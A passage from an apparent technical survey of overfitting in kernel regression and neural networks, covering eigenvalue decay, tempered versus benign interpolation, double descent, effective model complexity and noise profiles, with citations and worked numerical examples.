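How fast the eigenvalues decay depends on how smooth the kernel is where x = x′. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) with bandwidth w, has a sharp peak there, and so does the tangent kernel of a ReLU network. For a network with one hidden layer and two inputs of length 1 at an angle u to each other, the tangent kernel equals 2(1 − u/π) cos u + (sin u)/π, which is about 2 − u/π for small u. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²), is smooth there.

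For data on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel decay as a power law with exponent α = 1 + 1/d, and the ReLU tangent kernel has the same exponent on a sphere. The predicted excess risk is therefore σ²/d, or 0.1σ² at d = 10. This risk shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay roughly like exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law, so ridgeless regression with a fixed Gaussian kernel is catastrophic.

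Mallinar and colleagues point out that almost any kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian one, is the tangent kernel of a wide network with some choice of activation function. Lazy networks can therefore be tempered or catastrophic, depending on the activation function. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel in finite dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for interpolation to be benign.

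Their synthetic experiments agree with these predictions. In one, they generated 10,000 independent Gaussian features with variances i^(−α) and set σ² to 1. With 1,024 training examples, the test error was already close to α for the exponents they tried. In another, they drew inputs from a sphere and used pure noise as labels, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. As n grew, the error went to zero for the Gaussian kernel with a small ridge, levelled off for the ridgeless Laplace kernel, and eventually climbed for the ridgeless Gaussian kernel.

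The test error can begin to diverge only when the training set is very large. On a sphere of dimension 1,000, the Gaussian kernel's error had not begun to diverge at a million examples. On the MNIST digits, with at most 60,000 examples, the kernel looked tempered, although it was more sensitive to noise than the Laplace kernel. Knowing that a kernel is catastrophic in the limit may therefore help little in predicting its error on a training set of realistic size.

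### How much depends on Gaussian features?

The error formula treats the values ψᵢ(x) as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not. On a circle, for example, the eigenfunctions of a Laplace or Gaussian kernel are sines and cosines, which are uncorrelated but not independent, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Mallinar and colleagues say that this step is not rigorous and justify it by the formula's close match with experiments.

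In one dimension, the formula can be checked without an experiment. As n grows, the Laplace fit approaches straight segments between neighbouring points, which have an excess risk of two thirds of σ². The formula, with α = 2, predicts σ², so it is right that the regime is tempered but overestimates the excess risk by half. In higher dimensions, the excess risk in the Laplace experiments falls like 1/d, but Mallinar and colleagues could not tell whether the constant multiplying 1/d is 1 or smaller.

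Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) later replaced part of the argument with proofs in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*. They proved that power-law eigenvalues give tempered overfitting for independent features, which need not be Gaussian as long as their extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, they proved that the excess risk grows at least in proportion to n.

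They also found that the tempered result depends on the features being independent. The fit inverts the matrix K(X, X), so if one of its eigenvalues is tiny, a little label noise can produce very large weights. With independent features and power-law decay, the smallest eigenvalue stays near nλₙ. With dependent features it can be far smaller, as they confirmed in simulations with sines and cosines. On inputs from a disk in the plane, the error of the Laplace kernel stayed bounded, while that of a ReLU tangent kernel grew with n. Cheng and colleagues conclude that classifying power-law decay as tempered "might be too optimistic".

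The disk experiment is suggestive, but I would not call it decisive.

The paper's formula for the tangent kernel holds for inputs of length 1, where the power law applies. Inside the disk, the same formula is smooth at x = x′, so the eigenvalues there may decay faster.

Barzilai and Shamir object to the Gaussian assumption more generally. For a Gaussian kernel with Gaussian inputs, they show that the third and higher moments of the eigenfunctions can grow without limit as i increases, so later features produce increasingly extreme values. Without assuming Gaussian features, they prove that power-law kernels satisfying mild regularity conditions are "nearly tempered", meaning that the error from noise is at most of order σ²n^(2(α−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1 + 1/d and a million examples, the factor n^(2(α−1)) is about 16 at d = 10 and 1.3 at d = 100. This upper bound allows slow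 divergence but doesn't prove that it happens. In their simulation on a disk, however, the error from noise did appear to diverge for a related kernel for a three-layer network.

*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) also gives the Gaussian shortcut some support. It reports that, under minimal assumptions, replacing the true features with Gaussian ones does not change the performance of kernel ridge regression. The shortcut may be more reliable there than for exact interpolation because a ridge penalty keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. For ridgeless fits in low dimension, the eigenvalues alone do not seem to determine whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

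### Can a better bandwidth make interpolation benign?

The trichotomy keeps the kernel fixed, but in practice people reduce a kernel's bandwidth as they collect more data. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that for the Laplace kernel in any fixed dimension, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit stays away from zero even if the bandwidth depends on the data. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, proved a similar result for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels.

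In one-dimensional plots of interpolation with the Laplace kernel, none of the bandwidths shown recovers the target, including intermediate ones. The fit roughly connects the training points with straight lines when the bandwidth is large, and is close to zero except near those points when it is small.

These theorems rule out benign overfitting without saying how bad the alternative is. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, answer that question for the Gaussian kernel with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, though they rely on the Gaussian-feature formula. The outcome depends on how the bandwidth compares with the typical distance between neighbouring training points:

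- If the bandwidth shrinks faster than this distance, the fit becomes a set of isolated spikes. Overfitting is tempered, but the limiting test error is no lower than that of always predicting zero.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the test error diverges.
- If the two stay in proportion, the test error stays bounded, but it is worse than predicting zero once the noise is strong enough relative to the signal. Whether the fit can beat zero when the noise is weak is an open question.

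These results do not hold for kernels of every shape. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) obtain benign overfitting in fixed dimension by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) derives further lower bounds for kernels without such a spike.

### When the sample size is a power of the dimension

The behavior changes if the dimension grows with the number of training points. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on x·x′, as the Gaussian, Laplace and tangent kernels do on this domain. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. For d = 100, there are one constant, 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic eigenfunctions. In general, the number of eigenfunctions of degree k grows like d^k.

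Let n = d^τ, and let l be τ rounded down. There are about d^l eigenfunctions of degree l or less. When τ is not a whole number, this is fewer than n, so there are enough examples to estimate their coefficients. Degree l + 1 alone has about d^(l+1) eigenfunctions, far more than n, all with the same small eigenvalue. These eigenfunctions form the long flat tail that benign overfitting requires, and as in the linear case, they act as a ridge penalty on the lower degrees.

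The linear theory's two noise terms, k*/n and n/R, become d^(l−τ) and d^(τ−l−1). Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, proved for a class of smooth kernels that the cost of noise is exactly of order

σ²(d^(l−τ) + d^(τ−l−1)).

If τ is not an integer, both terms go to zero. If τ is an integer, the first term stays constant and the overfitting is tempered. Barzilai and Shamir had earlier proved a matching upper bound for non-integer τ. Their bound also covers ReLU tangent kernels and does not assume Gaussian features.

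More data can therefore make noise more harmful for a while. At d = 100 and n = 1,000, the first term is about 101/1,000 = 0.10, from the constant and linear eigenfunctions, and the second is about 1,000/5,049 = 0.20, from the quadratic ones. Near n = 5,000, there are about as many quadratic eigenfunctions as examples, and the error from noise is of the same order as σ². By n = 30,000, both terms are about 0.17. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry*, found this repeated rise and fall in their bound on the error. These numbers leave out constant factors. The error from noise vanishes slowly as d grows, shrinking only like 1/√d even when n is d raised to a power halfway between two whole numbers.

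The signal imposes a stricter limit. With n = d^τ examples, the kernel learns the parts of the target up to degree l and almost nothing of higher degree, so overfitting is benign only if the higher-degree parts are absent or vanish as d grows. Suppose, unrealistically, that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. There would be 3,073 constant and linear eigenfunctions and about 4.7 million quadratic ones. The noise terms would be small, about 0.06 and 0.01, but the kernel could learn little beyond linear functions of the pixels.

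Interpolation may not be the best choice even where it is benign. Zhang, Lu and Lin show that when τ is above one half and the target is smooth enough, the error of the interpolating fit shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate.

In fixed dimension the same mechanism fails because successive high degrees have nearly equal numbers of eigenfunctions, so no gap opens between a small head and a much larger tail. Medvedev and colleagues, again using the Gaussian-feature formula, looked for the slowest growth in dimension that still produces a gap. They found that d = log₂ n grows too slowly for a class of kernels on the sphere, while d = 2^√(log₂ n) grows fast enough for the Gaussian kernel, though still more slowly than any power of n. Both rules give d = 16 at n = 65,536, so an experiment of that size could not be used to distinguish the two limits.

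For lazy networks, these results partly settle what replaces d in the linear theory's bound σ²n/d. It is the number of nonlinear features that share the tail, which depends on both the input dimension and the degree. It can't be the input dimension itself, because overfitting can be benign even when n is far larger than that.

### Memorising facts while learning a rule

Randomly labelled examples are sometimes worth remembering, as irregular verbs are, though so far they have only been a nuisance. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a learner that has to learn a rule and also memorize random labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and n and d grow in proportion. With probability 1 − ρ, a label follows the rule, which is the sign of w*·x. With probability ρ, it is a "fact", a random choice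 between +1 and −1.

Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so the training data are the same as if label noise had flipped a fraction ρ/2 of the labels. But Farné and colleagues score predictors differently, measuring the error on new inputs, where the rule gives the right answer, separately from the error on the facts in the training set. A predictor that learned the rule perfectly but ignored the facts would get half the facts wrong.

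Without a ridge penalty, all the nonlinear kernels in the study fit every label, so they recall every fact. But the penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs is often positive, and with a positive penalty the fit no longer recalls some facts. In kernel ridge regression with a tuned penalty, many kernels reach the lowest error on new inputs, but far fewer do so while recalling every fact. The built-in ridge may explain this. If the nonlinear part of a kernel supplies the right amount of regularisation, adding an explicit penalty doesn't improve predictions, and the fit that interpolates exactly also predicts best.

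This is a more demanding standard than benign overfitting. The interpolating fit must be as good as the best regularised fit, which is possible even when noise leaves both with a positive excess risk.

### What lazy training leaves out

The reduction to kernel regression takes the width m to infinity first and the sample size n afterwards. Real networks have finite width, and an error bound of order 1/√m for a fixed training set does not guarantee that the approximation stays accurate as n grows. At finite width, the number of features also matters, and the error of random-feature regression peaks when that number equals n. The trichotomy also assumes training to an exact fit, whereas stopping early acts like a ridge penalty.

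The larger omission is feature learning. A lazy network's kernel does not depend on the labels, so training cannot adapt it to the input directions that matter. Suppose the target is a cubic polynomial of a single coordinate in 100 dimensions. The kernel treats all 171,600 cubic eigenfunctions alike, so learning the cubic part takes a comparable number of examples. A network that learned the relevant coordinate would reduce the problem to one dimension.

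Architecture also matters less in this theory than it seems to in practice. Barzilai and Shamir note that skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers, do not change how fast the tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay, so the theory predicts the same rates with and without them.

Farné and colleagues compared fixed and learned features on a version of their task built from CIFAR-10 images. With fixed kernels, the conflict between recalling the facts and predicting well on new images persisted. It was much weaker with representations learned by deeper networks, where the fit still recalled the facts and predicted better on new images.

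## Does the error peak at the interpolation threshold appear in deep networks?

The error peak appears in deep networks when the labels are noisy and training runs long enough to fit them exactly. It is much milder than the peak in linear regression, which is infinite at d = n. Its position depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters, and it often vanishes when the labels are clean or training stops early.

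### Why barely fitting the data is worse than fitting it easily

At the threshold, a linear model has just enough parameters to fit the training data, so only one exact fit exists, and it can have a large error on new inputs. Suppose the true function is zero and two training examples have noisy labels of 1 and −1. Their features are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The examples differ only in the second feature, and only by 0.2, so the only weights that fit both labels are (0, 10). A new input with features (1, 1) gets a prediction of 10, although the true value is 0.

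Adding a third feature that equals 1 for the first example and −1 for the second allows many exact fits. The one with the smallest norm has weights of about (0, 0.10, 0.99). The squared norm drops from 100 to 0.99, and the prediction for a new input whose features all equal 1 is 1.09.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) made double descent widely known. It explained that a larger model contains more exact fits, so its minimum-norm fit has a smaller norm. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the error peak to work by Manfred Opper about three decades before the 2018 paper.

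### Random features and lazily trained networks

The simplest network with a peak has one hidden layer of m units whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights. This is linear regression on m random features, so an exact fit to n training examples becomes possible at m = n, whatever the input dimension. Belkin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 10,000 MNIST digits. With 10,000 features, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, it outperformed the best small model, and the kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features did best.

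Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the full error curve for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with m, n and d growing in proportion. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the error at m = n diverges. Only label noise causes this divergence in the equal-variance linear model, but with random features it happens even when the labels are noiseless and the target is linear. A limited number of random ReLU units cannot reproduce the target exactly, and the part they miss acts like noise.

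If the penalty is tuned for each m, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as the network widens. The error is lowest when m is far larger than n. If the signal is also strong enough relative to the noise, the best penalty at such widths is vanishingly small, because the random features already supply a built-in ridge penalty, as in the linear theory.

In a network with m hidden units and d inputs, training the first layer in the lazy regime raises the number of adjustable weights from m to about md. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved that such a network can fit any n labels once md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with d = 20, the test error rose sharply where md was close to n. With 4,304 examples, md equals n at a width of about 215, whereas a random-feature model would need 4,304 units to reach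 its threshold.

The error fell quickly on either side of the threshold, whether they added units or examples. At large widths it levelled off at the error of the infinite-width kernel. Their theorems on test error cover only the region where md is well above n, so their evidence for the peak comes from simulation.

In both models, the peak occurs where the number of trained weights equals n, and the input dimension affects the peak's location only by changing the number of trained weights. This rule need not hold when networks learn features. In some networks with quadratic units, for example, the interpolation threshold does not depend on the width.

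### Experiments on fully trained networks

Belkin and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, using squared error. The test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. An exact fit should need about that many, because the network must match ten outputs for each example, one per class.

In this experiment, each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of the previous, smaller one, while networks above the threshold started from random weights. Allerbo and Schön reran it (*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, 2026) and found that the second descent begins exactly where the starting weights change, so it may be an artefact of that change. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Belkin and colleagues also tried random starting weights at every size and still found a clear double descent,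 though the results varied more. Allerbo and Schön themselves found a peak on CIFAR-10 with random starting weights throughout.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports no peak; test error keeps falling as networks widen. Belkin and colleagues suggest that experiments can miss the peak because it covers a narrow range of sizes and because practitioners usually stop training before the network fits the training data exactly.

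Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues ran the classic study of deeper networks, *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of three architectures: ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network with skip connections), a plain five-layer convolutional network, and a transformer for translating sentences. In the image experiments, they gave up to 20% of the training examples a random wrong label and trained for as many as 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). The table lists where they found peaks.

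| Task and network | Added label noise | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | None | Yes | No |
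| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

The five-layer rows are for stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the five-layer network had a peak even on clean CIFAR-10 labels.

The peak over training time appears only in networks that are larger than they need to be to fit the data. In a large ResNet18 trained with 20% label noise, the test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data had the ordinary U-shaped test error curve, so stopping early was best. Small networks kept improving throughout training.

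Extra data can also push a model into the peak, because a network that easily fitted a small training set may barely fit a larger one. For some transformer sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences raised the test loss. Some five-layer image networks did no better with four times as much data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in the linear model. With 100 Gaussian features, the noise term rises from 1.02σ² for 50 examples to 10σ² for 90.

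### Effective model complexity

Since width, training time and sample size all affect the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a single quantity to describe its position. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max{n : expected training error on n examples ≤ ε}.

"Deep Double Descent" defines effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error of at most ε, which it sets to 0.1. It hypothesizes that raising EMC lowers the test error when EMC is far below or far above the actual sample size n, but may lower or raise the error when EMC is close to n.

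Label noise and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image) both moved the peak toward larger networks because they make an exact fit harder.

However, the hypothesis has weak predictive power. Measuring EMC requires training the network on data sets of different sizes to see which ones it can fit, and this already locates the threshold experimentally. Near the threshold, the hypothesis allows test error to either rise or fall as EMC increases. It also doesn't specify the height of the peak or the width of the region around it, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε. The linear formula, by contrast, gives the peak's position, width and height from n, d and σ².

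### How closely does the deep peak match the linear one?

The peak seems to have a similar cause. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s, each with its own random draw of label noise, and combined their predictions on each test image by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold, as expected if the fit there depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

The error of a linear model kept at the interpolation threshold diverges as the amount of data grows, but there is no sign in the deep-network experiments that the peak gets higher in this way. The transformer's loss curve was generally lower with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000, and its peak occurred at a larger model size. Results at a few sample sizes cannot establish a limit, but these do not support calling deep networks at the threshold catastrophic.

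Finite training time may be one reason the peak stays finite, since the most harmful weights grow last. In the example with two features, gradient descent moves the second weight toward 10 about 100 times more slowly than it moves the first toward its final value, because the training inputs vary so little along the second feature.

This also explains why early stopping helps. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, although ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels still showed one. They found no case where more data made performance worse under optimal early stopping.

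Weight decay, the usual ridge penalty for networks, prevents the peak less reliably if its strength is fixed in advance, and the five-layer networks still had a peak with it. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied its strength for a ResNet18, the test error followed a double-descent curve much like the one for width. A badly chosen penalty can thus put a network at the peak, which is consistent with the linear result that a tuned penalty avoids it.

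Double descent also becomes stronger with label noise in later experiments. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports no double descent in test error with clean labels, and double descent that grows as the noise increases to 20% and 60%. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds the same pattern over training time with 0%, 10% and 20% noise.

The peaks without added noise on CIFAR-100 and translation look more like the random-feature case, where the part of the target that the model cannot represent acts like noise. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a deterministic rule, too complicated for the network to learn, changes some labels. The Bayes risk stays the same, since a perfect predictor could undo the changes, but the network would have the same peak as with random noise.

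### Does the peak come from counting parameters badly?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some double-descent curves combine results from two different experiments. Belkin and colleagues had also reported a peak for decision trees, which predict by sorting inputs into groups called leaves. Belkin's group first increased the number of leaves in one tree, and when the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more trees. Both changes add parameters, but adding leaves lets a tree fit the data more closely, while averaging trees smooths out noise. Curth and colleagues found that neither change on its own produces a second descent. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

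This objection also applies to linear regression on random features, even though only the number of features changes. Curth and colleagues show that the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to summarising all the features in n combinations and then running ordinary least squares on those. Up to n features, each new feature adds a coefficient to estimate. Beyond n, new features only improve the combinations. By changing when they switched from adding coefficients to improving the combinations, they could move the peak away from m = n or create several peaks.

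They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. For a prediction that is a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, the effective number is n times the average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. For k-nearest-neighbour averaging, it is n/k. When they measured this number on test inputs and plotted the error against it, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

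However, this measure is almost the error itself. Independent label noise gives a prediction a variance of σ²Σᵢ sᵢ(x)², so the effective number of parameters on test inputs equals n/σ² times the noise term in the excess risk. With 100 examples, this gives 10,000 effective parameters for 102 Gaussian features but only about 101 for 200 features. Allerbo and Schön object that double descent disappears by construction when error is plotted against such a measure. The redrawn curves are correct, but they don't explain why the noise term peaks.

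Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of their study, and the two-axes objection has less force there. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same training recipe across the widths in each experiment. The peaks they found over training time and sample size occur in networks with a fixed number of parameters, so those peaks can't be an artifact of how parameters are counted.

The more general criticism that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity does apply to deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective number of parameters to neural networks by using a separate linear approximation for each training step. In networks trained to tell cats from dogs, they linked double descent to a growing difference between the effective number of parameters on training inputs and on test inputs.

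Allerbo and Schön measure a model's complexity by how dissimilar its feature vectors are across inputs. For a neural network, they use the gradients with respect to the weights as the features. When error is plotted against this measure, the peak remains for random features but disappears for networks trained on CIFAR-10, because their complexity eventually falls as they get wider. Fixed and learned features therefore differ in this respect, but the peak is still a practical problem, since anyone who chooses a network by its width can choose one at the peak.

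### Measurements on newer models

Recent experiments have found the peak in new settings, mostly with deliberately noisy labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports it in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The peak appeared with different activation functions, noise levels and optimisers.

*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. LoRA adapts a pretrained network by freezing its weights and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank determines how many parameters it has. Ma applied LoRA to a small image transformer, using 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 20% of which had wrong labels.

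The test loss was lowest at rank 1 and peaked at rank 64, where it was 0.53 nats higher. The network at the peak therefore gave the correct label about 41% less probability, in the geometric mean, than the network at rank 1. With clean labels, the loss rose only mildly.

Counting parameters would have put this peak in the wrong place. Belkin and colleagues' rule of one parameter per example and class gives a threshold of 500,000 parameters, or a rank of about 104, but training accuracy had already passed 99% at rank 24.

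The second descent was also slow. At rank 192, where the correction can represent any change to the adapted weights, the loss had recovered only 0.03 of the 0.53 nats. It matched ordinary fine-tuning of the same weights only at rank 576, which trains four times as many weights as fine-tuning does. For this model, the correction with the fewest trained weights performed best.

Networks trained from scratch gained much more from size. Ma trained ResNet18s of different widths on noisy labels, and past the peak, their test loss fell below its lowest value before the peak by 0.20 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 nats on the CIFAR-100 images. In a transformer trained from scratch, however, the loss rose again at the largest widths. Earlier work had linked this "final ascent" to high noise and small samples.

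The peak is much harder to find in ordinary large-scale training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, and suggests that early stopping and similar regularisation may be the reason. Large data sets also keep networks from reaching the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they too do not come close to fitting it exactly.

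## Which regime do deep networks trained on noisy labels fall into?

Image classifiers that fit every noisy training label have so far looked tempered. As the training set grows, their test error levels off at roughly the share of training labels that are wrong. At low noise levels, small transformers trained on arithmetic have test error far below that share and are close to benign.

### How to read a noise profile

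To find a network's regime, Mallinar and colleagues flip a share p of the training labels, train the network until it fits all the labels, and measure its error on correctly labeled test examples. They repeat this for several values of p and increasing training set sizes n. Each n gives a curve of test error against p, and the noise profile is the curve these approach as n grows.

If the test labels are correct, the best possible error is zero instead of p, because with two classes and p below one half the correct label remains the more common one. (An error of e on correct labels corresponds to an error of p + (1 − 2p)e on noisy labels.) A benign profile is therefore zero for every p below one half, a catastrophic profile jumps to 50% as soon as there is any noise, and a tempered profile lies in between.

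The following invented numbers illustrate the difference. They give the clean test error of two imaginary methods that both fit every training label.

| Method | n | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,000 | 4% | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Benign | 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Benign | 100,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Tempered | 1,000 | 4% | 13% | 23% | 33% |
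| Tempered | 10,000 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 31% |
| Tempered | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Noise raises both methods' error at every n shown. As n grows, the increase keeps shrinking for the benign method, while the tempered method's error levels off.

### Networks level off above zero

In their main experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28×10, a 28-layer image network with many more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals (birds, cats, deer and dogs) and vehicles (planes, cars, ships and trucks), which left 40,000 training images. They used no weight decay or dropout, since these make it harder to fit wrong labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and as the number of training images grew, it converged to a limit above zero.

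The result was the same with all ten classes and up to 90% of the labels changed to a random other class. A benign classifier would make almost no mistakes at any noise level below 90%, because the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. A single run of VGG-19, an older design without skip connections, also gave a tempered profile on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with images from Tiny ImageNet.

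Mallinar and colleagues found that stopping training early changed the regime. They trained Wide ResNets on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, restricted to the digits 0 and 1. Networks that fitted every label quickly settled into a roughly straight noise profile, but when they chose the stopping point by cross-validation, the error approached zero as n grew, even with a lot of noise. Similarly, a fully connected network trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones looked benign after one pass through the data but was tempered after reaching 100% training accuracy.

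Mallinar and colleagues tested whether these networks do better on an easier task. They drew inputs from a sphere in ten dimensions and made the correct label +1 everywhere, so the network only had to learn a constant. They then flipped some labels to −1. With even slight noise, a three-layer network still failed to learn the constant from as many as 360,000 training points.

A regression version of this task used inputs from a sphere in five dimensions, a true function equal to 1 everywhere, and labels with Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the Bayes risk was 1. In a network with four layers of about 500 units, the training and test errors first fell together, and the test error came close to 1. Once the training error fell below 1, the network had begun to fit the noise, and the test error rose for the rest of training. The test error ended on a plateau above the Bayes risk, at nearly the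 same level for different n.

The evidence for a plateau is good but not conclusive. An error that fell like 1/ln n, as it can in the barely benign linear case, would drop only from 20% to about 17% between 10,000 and 40,000 images. On a plot, that could easily be mistaken for a tempered method whose error is still approaching its plateau. The sphere experiment is more convincing because it has more data and a target that is trivial to learn. The limit also can't be taken literally, because each experiment kept the architecture fixed, and a network of fixed size cannot fit arbitrary labels once n is large enough.

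All of these experiments also used artificial noise, flipping labels at random regardless of what the image looked like. Human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous images, so a profile measured with random flips may not predict how much those mistakes matter.

### Why the error matches the share of wrong labels

Mallinar and colleagues noticed that their classification profiles all seemed to approach a line of slope one, where flipping 20% of the labels leads to about 20% error on clean test data. One-nearest-neighbour has exactly this profile in the limit, because each prediction copies a single noisy label.

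Networks appear to do something similar. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a Wide ResNet to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. Although only 3% of all labels were wrong, and the labels did not identify which animals were cats, the network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and treated the other animals almost normally.

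They then relabeled a share p of one CIFAR-10 class as another and varied p from 0 to 1. The best classifier would ignore the wrong labels until they became the majority, so its error on that class would jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5. The network's error stayed close to p. In another test, half of each class kept its correct label, 20% was given one wrong label and 30% another. The network's test predictions for each class were split among the three labels in nearly the same proportions.

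From these observations, Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured that when inputs are sorted into *distinguishable* groups, an interpolating network's test predictions within each group have about the same distribution as the training labels in that group. Groups are distinguishable if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, could learn to sort new inputs into them almost perfectly. If the conjecture holds, the groups are the true classes, and a share p of each class is mislabelled, then the network will be wrong on about a share p of new examples, so test error rises with p at a slope of one.

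The condition on groups matters, since a fully connected network did not reproduce the cat result because it cannot reliably tell cats from dogs even when trained on correct labels. The conjecture also covers data without added noise. AlexNet, an early image network, correctly identifies only 56.5% of ImageNet test images, but it labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%.

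So far, the conjecture describes what networks do but does not explain it. Nakkiran and Bansal proved it for one-nearest-neighbour, but not for networks. Their proof assumes the mild condition that the nearest training point to a random test point is distributed almost like a random draw from the data. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error of deep networks when an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the training labels. As n grows, the bound levels off at a value proportional to that share and to the width of the network, up to logarithmic factors. This is compatible with tempered overfitting but does not establish it, because the actual error could keep falling after the bound levels off.

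Kernel theory predicts less damage in regression, where the profile of a ReLU tangent kernel on a ten-dimensional sphere rises with the noise variance at a slope of only about 0.1. Mallinar and colleagues suggest this is an important difference between classification and regression.

However, classification alone does not force a slope of one. Suppose a classifier interpolates linearly between noisy labels of +1 and −1 and predicts the sign. In one dimension, it is wrong everywhere between two wrong labels and on half of the segment between a right and a wrong one, so its error is p² + p(1 − p) = p. In d dimensions, it interpolates within simplices that have d + 1 training points at their corners. A single wrong corner decides the prediction only if its weight is above one half, which happens with probability 1/2^d. For small p, the error is therefore about (d + 1)p/2^d, or 0.01p in ten dimensions.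 This classifier is also tempered, but its profile starts out a hundred times flatter than those of the networks. The slope of one therefore seems to come from how networks fit labels, and the reason for it is still unknown.

### Noise that a network stores and noise that it expresses

A network can memorise a wrong label without the label affecting its other predictions. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measures memorisation and this effect separately, using entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome.

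Every network that interpolates a given training set stores the same amount of label noise, whether its overfitting is benign or not. Once the inputs are known, n noisy labels have n·H(Y|X) bits of uncertainty, where H(Y|X) is the entropy of one label given its input. The network's weights remove all of this uncertainty, because running the network on the training inputs recovers the labels. With 20% of two-class labels flipped, H(Y|X) is 0.72 bits, so any network that fits 40,000 such labels stores about 29,000 bits of noise.

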